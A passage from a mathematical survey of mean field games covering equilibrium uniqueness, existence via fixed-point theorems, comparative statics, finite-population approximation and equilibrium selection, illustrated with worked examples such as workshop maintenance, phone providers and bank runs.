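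where $x$ is its quality, $a$ its investment and $d$ the cost of a unit of investment. With $\theta = 0.5$, raising quality from 0 to 3 gains $\tilde c$ if all rivals have quality 0, but only $\tilde c/2$ if they all have quality 3. Profits therefore have *decreasing differences* in the firm's own state and the population's.

Quality changes according to $x' = ((1-\delta)x + k(a))\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random shock. The function $k$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave, and the model assumes $k(0) > 0$. Otherwise a firm with quality 0 that did not invest would stay at 0 forever, which could create a second invariant distribution. The model also assumes that $1-\delta$ times the largest shock is below 1, which keeps quality bounded.

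The theorem also covers some models with two state variables, because $Q$ needs to be monotone in only one of them. In a model of online sellers, for instance, the states are a seller's average rating and number of reviews, and the proof uses only the rating.

The same reasoning gives comparative statics. Suppose a change, such as a lower investment cost, raises $Q$ for every conjecture. If $H$ were lower in the new equilibrium, firms would face weaker rivals as well as lower costs. Both would lead to higher states, so $H$ could not be lower. Competition can therefore weaken the direct effect but cannot reverse it. In the workshop game with $w = 0.9$, a subsidy of 0.09 raises the response to the old equilibrium by 0.05 but raises the equilibrium by only 0.033.

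Adlakha and Johari's theorem on parameters does not apply here because it requires an increasing response map. Its conclusion, that the whole distribution rises, is also stronger than Light and Weintraub's. Their result ranks the equilibria only by $H$, so average capacity may rise without the new distribution dominating the old one.

### Existence from continuity and convexity

The uniqueness theorem shows that there is at most one equilibrium. To prove that one exists, researchers return to continuity. Light and Weintraub, Neumann, and *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010; journal version 2015) all prove existence this way, without assuming a direction for the response.

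| Result | States | Continuity | Role of convexity or uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann | Finitely many, with finitely many actions | Transition rates are Lipschitz continuous in the population distribution, and rewards are continuous in it | Players may randomise, so the set of responses is convex |
| Adlakha and colleagues | Possibly unbounded lists of whole numbers | Payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous in the action and the population distribution jointly | Players randomise over finitely many actions, or the optimal strategy is unique |
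| Light and Weintraub | A compact set | Payoffs and transitions are jointly continuous, and feasible sets are continuous in the state | The optimal strategy is unique, so the map is single-valued |

(Lipschitz continuity means that the change in a rate is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution.)

Proofs that the optimal strategy is unique usually rely on concavity. Light and Weintraub assume that payoffs and transitions are concave and that the set of feasible actions is convex and grows with the state, but these assumptions don't quite guarantee uniqueness. For example, if one action can take any value from 0 to $x^2$ in state $x$, the value function can be convex in the state, and two investment levels can then both be optimal. The proof also requires every average of feasible state-action pairs to be feasible, which holds when the feasible actions are the same interval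 in every state.

Randomisation makes the set of responses convex because one can average the shares of players in each state who take each action. In the original workshop game, never maintaining leads to a share of 0.2 with current equipment and always maintaining leads to 0.7. These average to 0.45. Half of the workshops in this average maintain, making up $0.35/0.45 \approx 78$ per cent of those with current equipment and $0.15/0.55 \approx 27$ per cent of the rest. If workshops maintain with these probabilities, the invariant share is 0.45. Neumann uses the same substitution, which turns the requirement that the distribution be invariant into linear equations.

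However, the printed proof contains an error. For each conjecture, it selects the invariant distributions with the highest reward, which maximises the long-run average reward instead of the discounted one, so a fixed point need not be an equilibrium. The theorem still holds, since one can repair the proof by selecting every invariant distribution that uses only actions optimal under discounting. These distributions form a convex set, and the continuity assumptions ensure that limits of optimal actions are optimal.

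Neumann's example of two mobile phone providers illustrates the slip. Customers get the utility $\ln m_i$ from provider $i$, where $m_i$ is its market share, plus a constant. They switch at a low rate by accident and at a higher rate if they pay to switch. Let the constants be equal, the two rates 0.1 and 0.9, the switching cost 2 and the discount rate 0.2. Customers of the smaller provider then pay to switch if its share is below 0.269. There are five equilibria, in which the first provider's share is 0.1, 0.269, 0.5, 0.731 or 0.9. Customers randomise in the second and the fourth. The map in the printed proof would put the second at 0.378. (The logarithm is not continuous at zero, but no strategy can keep a share below 0.1, so one can restrict the conjectures.)

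In this game a higher share attracts more customers, so the order argument also applies. It shows that the smallest equilibrium is 0.1 and the largest is 0.9, whereas Kakutani's theorem implies only that some equilibrium exists.

Adlakha and colleagues must also rule out endless growth, because their states are unbounded and no invariant distribution exists if firms grow forever. They assume that the gain from a higher state vanishes as the state grows, and that a firm acting only for its current profit drifts downwards at high states. Very large firms then invest too little to keep growing, whatever they conjecture about their rivals. This puts a common bound on the tails of all invariant distributions and gives the compact set that Kakutani's theorem requires.

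In their version of the quality model, investment succeeds with probability $\alpha a/(1+\alpha a)$ and quality depreciates by one level with probability $\delta$. Away from the lowest level, quality changes on average by

$$\frac{\alpha a}{1+\alpha a} - \delta$$

per period. An equilibrium exists if $\theta < 1$. For $\theta \geq 1$, Adlakha and colleagues warn that one may not exist. At $\theta = 1$ exactly, however, an equilibrium still seems to exist. Each extra level then gains a firm $\tilde c/H$, where $H$ is the population's average of $y+1$. If firms expect a low $H$, they may grow without bound, so the response map is undefined there. But as the expected $H$ rises from the point where growth stops, the resulting average falls continuously from very high values to 1, so it must match the expectation somewhere.

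Another of their models includes spillovers, which let firms learn from better rivals. Strong rivals lower a firm's profit but help it improve, so the response map need not be increasing or decreasing. The proof still works if $\theta < 1$ and spillovers alone cannot stop large firms from shrinking. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the largest possible spillover must have less effect than 0.25 units of investment.

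### Shocks that raise an aggregate

One can also predict how the extreme equilibria move without knowing whether the response rises or falls. Acemoglu and Jensen (2015), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Large Dynamic Economies*, study economies in which people respond to a single aggregate $q$, such as capital per worker. They call a change a *positive shock* if it raises people's choices for given aggregates, and they prove that a positive shock never lowers the greatest or the least equilibrium aggregate.

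The idea is easiest to see when the response $\psi(q)$ is a continuous function on an interval. After a positive shock, the response to the old greatest equilibrium is at least as large as that equilibrium. The response to the top of the interval cannot exceed the top, so the graph of $\psi$ meets the diagonal at or above the old greatest equilibrium. Below the old least equilibrium, the graph was already above the diagonal and stays there, so no new equilibrium appears. This argument does not depend on the slope of $\psi$.

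The full proof must also account for each person's long-run behaviour, described by an invariant distribution. Since such distributions may not form a lattice, Acemoglu and Jensen build on Raymond Smithson's 1971 fixed-point theorem, which applies to set-valued maps on more general ordered spaces and requires a form of continuity.

Their main example is the Bewley–Aiyagari model, in which households save in case their labour income falls. More capital per worker raises wages and lowers the interest rate, so it can encourage or discourage saving. Even so, more patience or tighter borrowing limits raise capital per worker in the extreme equilibria. The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Jensen (2012), reports that riskier earnings have the same effect under several common utility functions.

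To prove that this model has only one equilibrium, Light and Weintraub must show that households save less when capital per worker is higher. They cite a 2020 result by Light that guarantees this if relative risk aversion is constant and at most 1 and firms can substitute easily enough between capital and labour.

The results on aggregates do not extend to individual workshops. Suppose that only half of the competing workshops, chosen at random, receive the subsidy of 0.09, again with $w = 0.9$. The equilibrium share with current equipment rises from 0.45 to about 0.467. This lowers the value of maintenance by 0.015, so the share of unsubsidised workshops that carry it out falls by 1.7 percentage points.

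## What the equilibrium says about a finite population

For a population of 50 or 5,000, a mean field equilibrium is an approximation. Tarski's theorem does not establish that players in a finite game would gain little by deviating from the continuum game's equilibrium strategy, or that the equilibria of finite games approach those of the continuum game as the population grows. Continuity in the population distribution, which the existence proof did not need, is important for both results.

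### Using the continuum's strategy in a finite game

Adlakha and Johari consider a game with $m$ players in which all but one use the strategy $\mu$ from a mean field equilibrium $(\mu,f)$, with starting states drawn independently from $f$. The remaining player may use any strategy, including one that tracks the exact states of all the others. They state that the most she can gain by abandoning $\mu$ tends to zero almost surely as $m$ grows, whatever her own starting state. They require the payoff to be bounded, and both the payoff and the kernel to be jointly continuous in the action and the population distribution. For the details with discrete states, they refer to their companion paper with Weintraub.

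One can prove this by comparing each period of the finite game with the continuum. Let $f_t$ be the actual distribution of the others' states in period $t$, and write $V(x)$ for $V(x \mid f)$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest error, over all states and actions, from replacing $f_t$ by $f$ in

$$\pi(x,a,f_t) + \beta \int_X V(x')\,P(dx' \mid x,a,f_t).$$

By the Bellman equation, this expression is at most $V(x) + \varepsilon_t$ whatever the player does. Multiply by $\beta^t$ and add over all periods. The values $V$ cancel except for the first, so no strategy earns more than

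$$V(x_0) + E\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \beta^t \varepsilon_t\Big].$$

Since $\mu$ attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, the same sum shows that its payoff is at least $V(x_0)$ minus an error term of the same kind. A player who deviates therefore gains at most the two error terms together.

Continuity makes $\varepsilon_t$ small when $f_t$ is close to $f$. The player can choose her action after seeing $f_t$, so the error must be small for all actions at once, which requires joint continuity. (With a continuum of states, $V$ must be continuous too.) The distribution $f_t$ starts close to $f$ by the law of large numbers. It stays close for any fixed number of periods because $f$ is invariant under $\mu$, the kernel is continuous, and a single player has little influence on the others. It may drift away later, but bounded payoffs and discounting make later periods unimportant.

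In the two-state game, suppose 50 players follow the low-equilibrium strategy of never acting. The share in state 1 then fluctuates around $3/14 \approx 0.214$ with a standard deviation of about 0.066. Acting is worthwhile only if the share is above 0.425 and likely to stay there. That threshold is more than three standard deviations above $3/14$, so even a player who watches everyone else almost never has a reason to deviate.

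### An equilibrium that only the continuum has

The theorem can fail if payoffs are discontinuous in the population distribution. In the steering game of *Submodular Mean Field Games*, the target is 1 if the population's final mean is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. In a variant that is not in the preprint, each player independently starts at $-2.5$ or $-1.5$ with equal probability.

A player who starts at $x_0$ and aims at the target $c$ ends at $(x_0+2c)/3$. If everyone aims at 1, half of the continuum ends at $-1/6$ and half at $1/6$. The final mean is exactly 0, so the target is 1, as everyone assumed, and this is an equilibrium.

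With finitely many players, the mean is negative whenever more than half of them happen to start at $-2.5$. With 100 players, this has probability 0.46, and the probability approaches one half as the population grows. A player who cannot see the others' starting points therefore faces a target that is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. Her expected cost is then about

$$\tfrac12(x-x_0)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (x-1)^2,$$

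which is smallest at $x = (x_0+1)/3$, where she would end if she aimed at $1/2$. Aiming at 1 takes her $1/3$ too far and costs her an extra $\tfrac32 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac16$. This loss does not shrink as the number of players grows. If she can see the others' starting points, she knows the target in advance and saves about $1/3$ on average.

The other equilibrium, in which everyone aims at 0, is an exact equilibrium for any number of players. Each player ends at $-5/6$ or $-1/2$, and the continuum's mean is $-2/3$. The mean of a finite population is always between $-5/6$ and $-1/2$, so the target is certain to be 0. A single player could change it only by moving so far that the effort would cost more than she could save.

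In this game the fragile equilibrium is the greatest one, and the order argument does not distinguish it from the robust one. The failure requires a coincidence in which the equilibrium mean lies exactly at the jump. If all starting points are 0.1 higher, the final mean in the high equilibrium is $1/30$, and the chance that a finite population's mean falls below 0 is about 2 per cent with 100 players and negligible with 1,000. In the two-state game whose payoff jumps at $m = 0.5$, both equilibria lie well away from the jump, so the payoff is continuous in the distribution near each of them and the argument for finite populations still works.

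### Myopic learning with 50 and 1,000 players

Adlakha and Johari simulated myopic learning in the security game with finitely many computers. Owners responded to the actual distribution of the other computers' levels, which is random in a finite population. With 50 players, the total variation distance between the population's distribution and the mean field distribution could be large, and it grew over time. With 1,000 players, the distance was much smaller, and after 1,000 rounds the population's distribution was very close to the one computed for the continuum.

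The error should grow somewhat over time. All computers start at level 0, so the finite population and the continuum agree exactly at first, and random variation separates them later. Sampling noise alone can also make the total variation distance large in a small population. If the continuum were spread evenly over the 51 levels, 50 independent draws from it would differ from it by about 0.37 on average, and 1,000 draws by about 0.09.

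For discrete states, Adlakha and Johari add that, for any fixed $t$, the finite population's distribution after $t$ rounds converges to the continuum's as the number of players grows. If the number of players is fixed instead, myopic learning can eventually leave the least equilibrium. In the two-state game with 50 players, random variation will probably push the share from around 0.214 past the threshold of 0.425 within a few thousand periods. Everyone then acts, and the population moves to the high equilibrium at 0.786. A return is much less likely, since the threshold is now about 5.5 standard deviations away. With 1,000 players, the threshold is 14 standard deviations above the low equilibrium, so the population stays there for practically any length of time.

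### From finite equilibria to the continuum

Approximate equilibria of a finite game can be quite different from its exact ones, so we must ask separately which mean field equilibria are limits of exact finite-player equilibria. For a general class of diffusion games, Daniel Lacker proved that every such limit is a weak mean field equilibrium, which may be a random mixture of ordinary ones. His result does not determine which equilibria can arise as limits when there are several.

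In *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) answer this for a game with two states, $-1$ and $1$. Each player chooses the rate $a$ at which she switches states, at a cost of $a^2/2$ per unit of time. At the deadline $T$, a player in state $x$ incurs a cost of $-xM$, where $M$ is the population's final mean, so she wants to be with the majority.

Suppose players expect a positive $M$. Those in state 1 stay there, and those in state $-1$ switch at the rate $2M/(1+M(T-t))$, which rises as the deadline approaches. If the initial mean is $m_0$, the expectation is correct when

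$$M = 1 - \frac{1-m_0}{(1+MT)^2}.$$

A higher expected mean leads to a higher final mean, as in the other games with complementarities. Negative values of $M$ satisfy the mirror image of this equation. With $T = 2$ and $m_0 = 0.2$ (60 per cent of players start in state 1), there are three equilibria, with final means of about $-0.83$, $-0.07$ and $0.90$.

The $N$-player game has only one equilibrium in strategies that depend on the date and everyone's current state, and one can compute it backwards from the deadline, when the costs are known. In this equilibrium, a player in the same state as the majority of the others never switches. If 60 per cent of a large population start in state 1, that majority can therefore only grow, which rules out the two mean field equilibria with a negative final mean and leaves the greatest. If the majority starts in state $-1$, the least one remains, so the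 middle equilibrium is never the limit from an uneven start.

Cecchin and colleagues also give rates of convergence for starting points away from an even split. Players' values in the finite game differ from the limiting values by at most a constant divided by $N$, and the expected distance between a player's path and the limiting one is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$. The constants grow without bound as the starting point approaches an even split. The limiting values form the *entropy solution* of the master equation, which is the standard choice among solutions with jumps. Here the jump is at the even split.

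The proof depends on the population never crossing that split. *On non-uniqueness in mean field games* (2019) proves a similar result for another two-state game, but leaves open a case where players can always jump to the other state, so a state can lose its majority.

### Starting exactly in the middle

Simulations by Cecchin and colleagues suggest that if the two-state population starts evenly split, it follows the least or the greatest equilibrium, each with probability one half. In *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018) prove a similar result for a diffusion. Players start at 0, have quadratic costs for effort and for distance from 0, and have a target position at the deadline. The target rises continuously from $-1$ to 1 as the population's mean increases. The game has three equilibria, with targets $-1$, 0 and 1.

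As the number of players grows, the finite game's equilibrium converges to a random choice between the targets $-1$ and 1, each with probability one half. The players' independent shocks move the mean away from zero by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. This deviation acts like a weak common noise, and the complementarity amplifies it. Adding an actual common noise to the continuum game and letting its strength go to zero gives the same limit. The least and greatest equilibria are therefore the two possible outcomes of a weak equilibrium whose randomness comes from the players' own shocks. If the game starts slightly to one side of 0, Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom expect only the equilibrium on that side to remain in the limit.

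The middle equilibrium has the lowest cost for each player, so choosing the cheapest equilibrium would give a different answer from either limit. The steering game shows why cost is a poor guide here. Let everyone start at 0 without noise, and let the target $c(y)$ rise linearly from $-1$ to 1 as the final mean $y$ goes from $-0.1$ to 0.1. The equilibria are $y = -2/3$, 0 and $2/3$. The lowest cost for target $c$ is $c^2/3$, so players pay $1/3$ in the outer equilibria and nothing in the middle one. But their cost includes the term $c(y)^2$, which no single player can influence. Without it, each equilibrium is a point where the derivative of

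$$\tfrac32 y^2 - 2\int_0^y c(s)\,ds$$

is zero. This function is about $-0.57$ at the outer equilibria and 0 at the middle one, which is a local maximum.

Such a function, whose minimisation gives the players' own optimality conditions, is called a *potential*. The two-state game also has one, the population's total switching cost minus $M^2/2$. In the example with $m_0 = 0.2$, its value is about $-0.11$ at the least equilibrium, 0.006 at the middle one and $-0.24$ at the greatest. Cecchin and colleagues prove that the $N$-player game selects the minimiser whenever it is unique. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020) extends the idea to games with a potential and any finite number of states. With a suitable common noise the equilibrium is unique, and as the noise vanishes it approaches minimisers of the potential problem.

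### Finite games with several equilibria

Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, compare finite and continuum versions of Nutz's bank-run model. Depositor $i$ has a signal $Y^i_t$ that rises over time, and she leaves when $Y^i_t + cu \geq r$, where $u$ is the share of others who have left, $c$ the strength of interaction and $r$ the interest rate. If $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution function of the signals, the response to $u$ is

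$$\Phi_t(u) = 1 - F_t(r - cu).$$

Here the finite game can also have several equilibria, because a group may leave together although none of its members would leave alone. If the continuum has a unique equilibrium, every sequence of finite-player equilibria converges to it. If there are several, the result depends on how $\Phi_t$ meets the diagonal:

- Where it crosses from above to below, the equilibrium is a limit of finite-player equilibria.
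- Where it crosses from below to above with a slope clearly greater than 1, it is not.
- Where it only touches the diagonal, either can happen.

The response map cannot cross the diagonal from below at the smallest or largest equilibrium share. If it has proper crossings at these shares for a dense set of dates, the extreme equilibria of the finite games converge to them. Finite-game equilibria can also converge to an equilibrium between the extremes, as in the messaging game, where the response map is flat around 0.7 and so crosses the diagonal there from above.

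To see why the other crossings fail, suppose that the messaging game's $n$ players draw their costs independently and evenly from the interval between 0.25 and 0.75. The continuum has equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the response has slope 2 at 0.5. Let $N(j)$ be the number of players with costs of at most $j/n$. An adopter sees $k-1$ other adopters and a non-adopter sees $k$, so $k$ players adopt in equilibrium only if

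$$N(k-1) = N(k) = k.$$

As in the bank-run model, a player compares her cost with the number of other adopters divided by $n$. Near $k = n/2$, the difference $N(j)-j$ rises by 1 per step on average, so the expected number of times it equals 1 is about one. An exact equilibrium also requires that no cost lie between $(k-1)/n$ and $k/n$. This interval contains about two costs on average, so it is empty with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The chance of an exact equilibrium near one half is therefore at most about 13.5 per cent, however many players there are. The middle equilibrium is still a good approximate equilibrium, because if the players with costs below 0.5 adopt and the others do not, hardly anyone can gain much by switching.

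An extreme equilibrium can also fail to be a limit of finite-player equilibria. In an example from Nutz and colleagues, $r = c = 1$ and each signal is $1/2$ or 2 with equal probability. Depositors with the signal 2 leave at once. The others have to leave if at least half of the population has gone. In the continuum, exactly half leave at first, so the others are indifferent and the least equilibrium share is $1/2$. In a finite population, the number with the signal 2 is above or below half by chance. The smallest equilibrium share therefore converges to a mixture, $1/2$ or 1 with equal probability, so no sequence of finite-player equilibria converges to $1/2$ alone. As in the steering game, the equilibrium lies exactly at a threshold. For signals with a continuous distribution, Nutz and colleagues show that adding an arbitrarily small constant to all signals turns every such contact into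 a proper crossing at a dense set of dates.

These models describe the population by a single number at each date, and much less is known about other models. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* proposes a selection rule for a class of games whose starting distribution consists of finitely many point masses. For almost every such distribution, the rule selects the equilibrium given by an entropy solution, which is also the limit as a small noise vanishes. It remains open whether the rule extends to other starting distributions, and whether the equilibria of $N$-player games converge to the equilibrium the rule selects.
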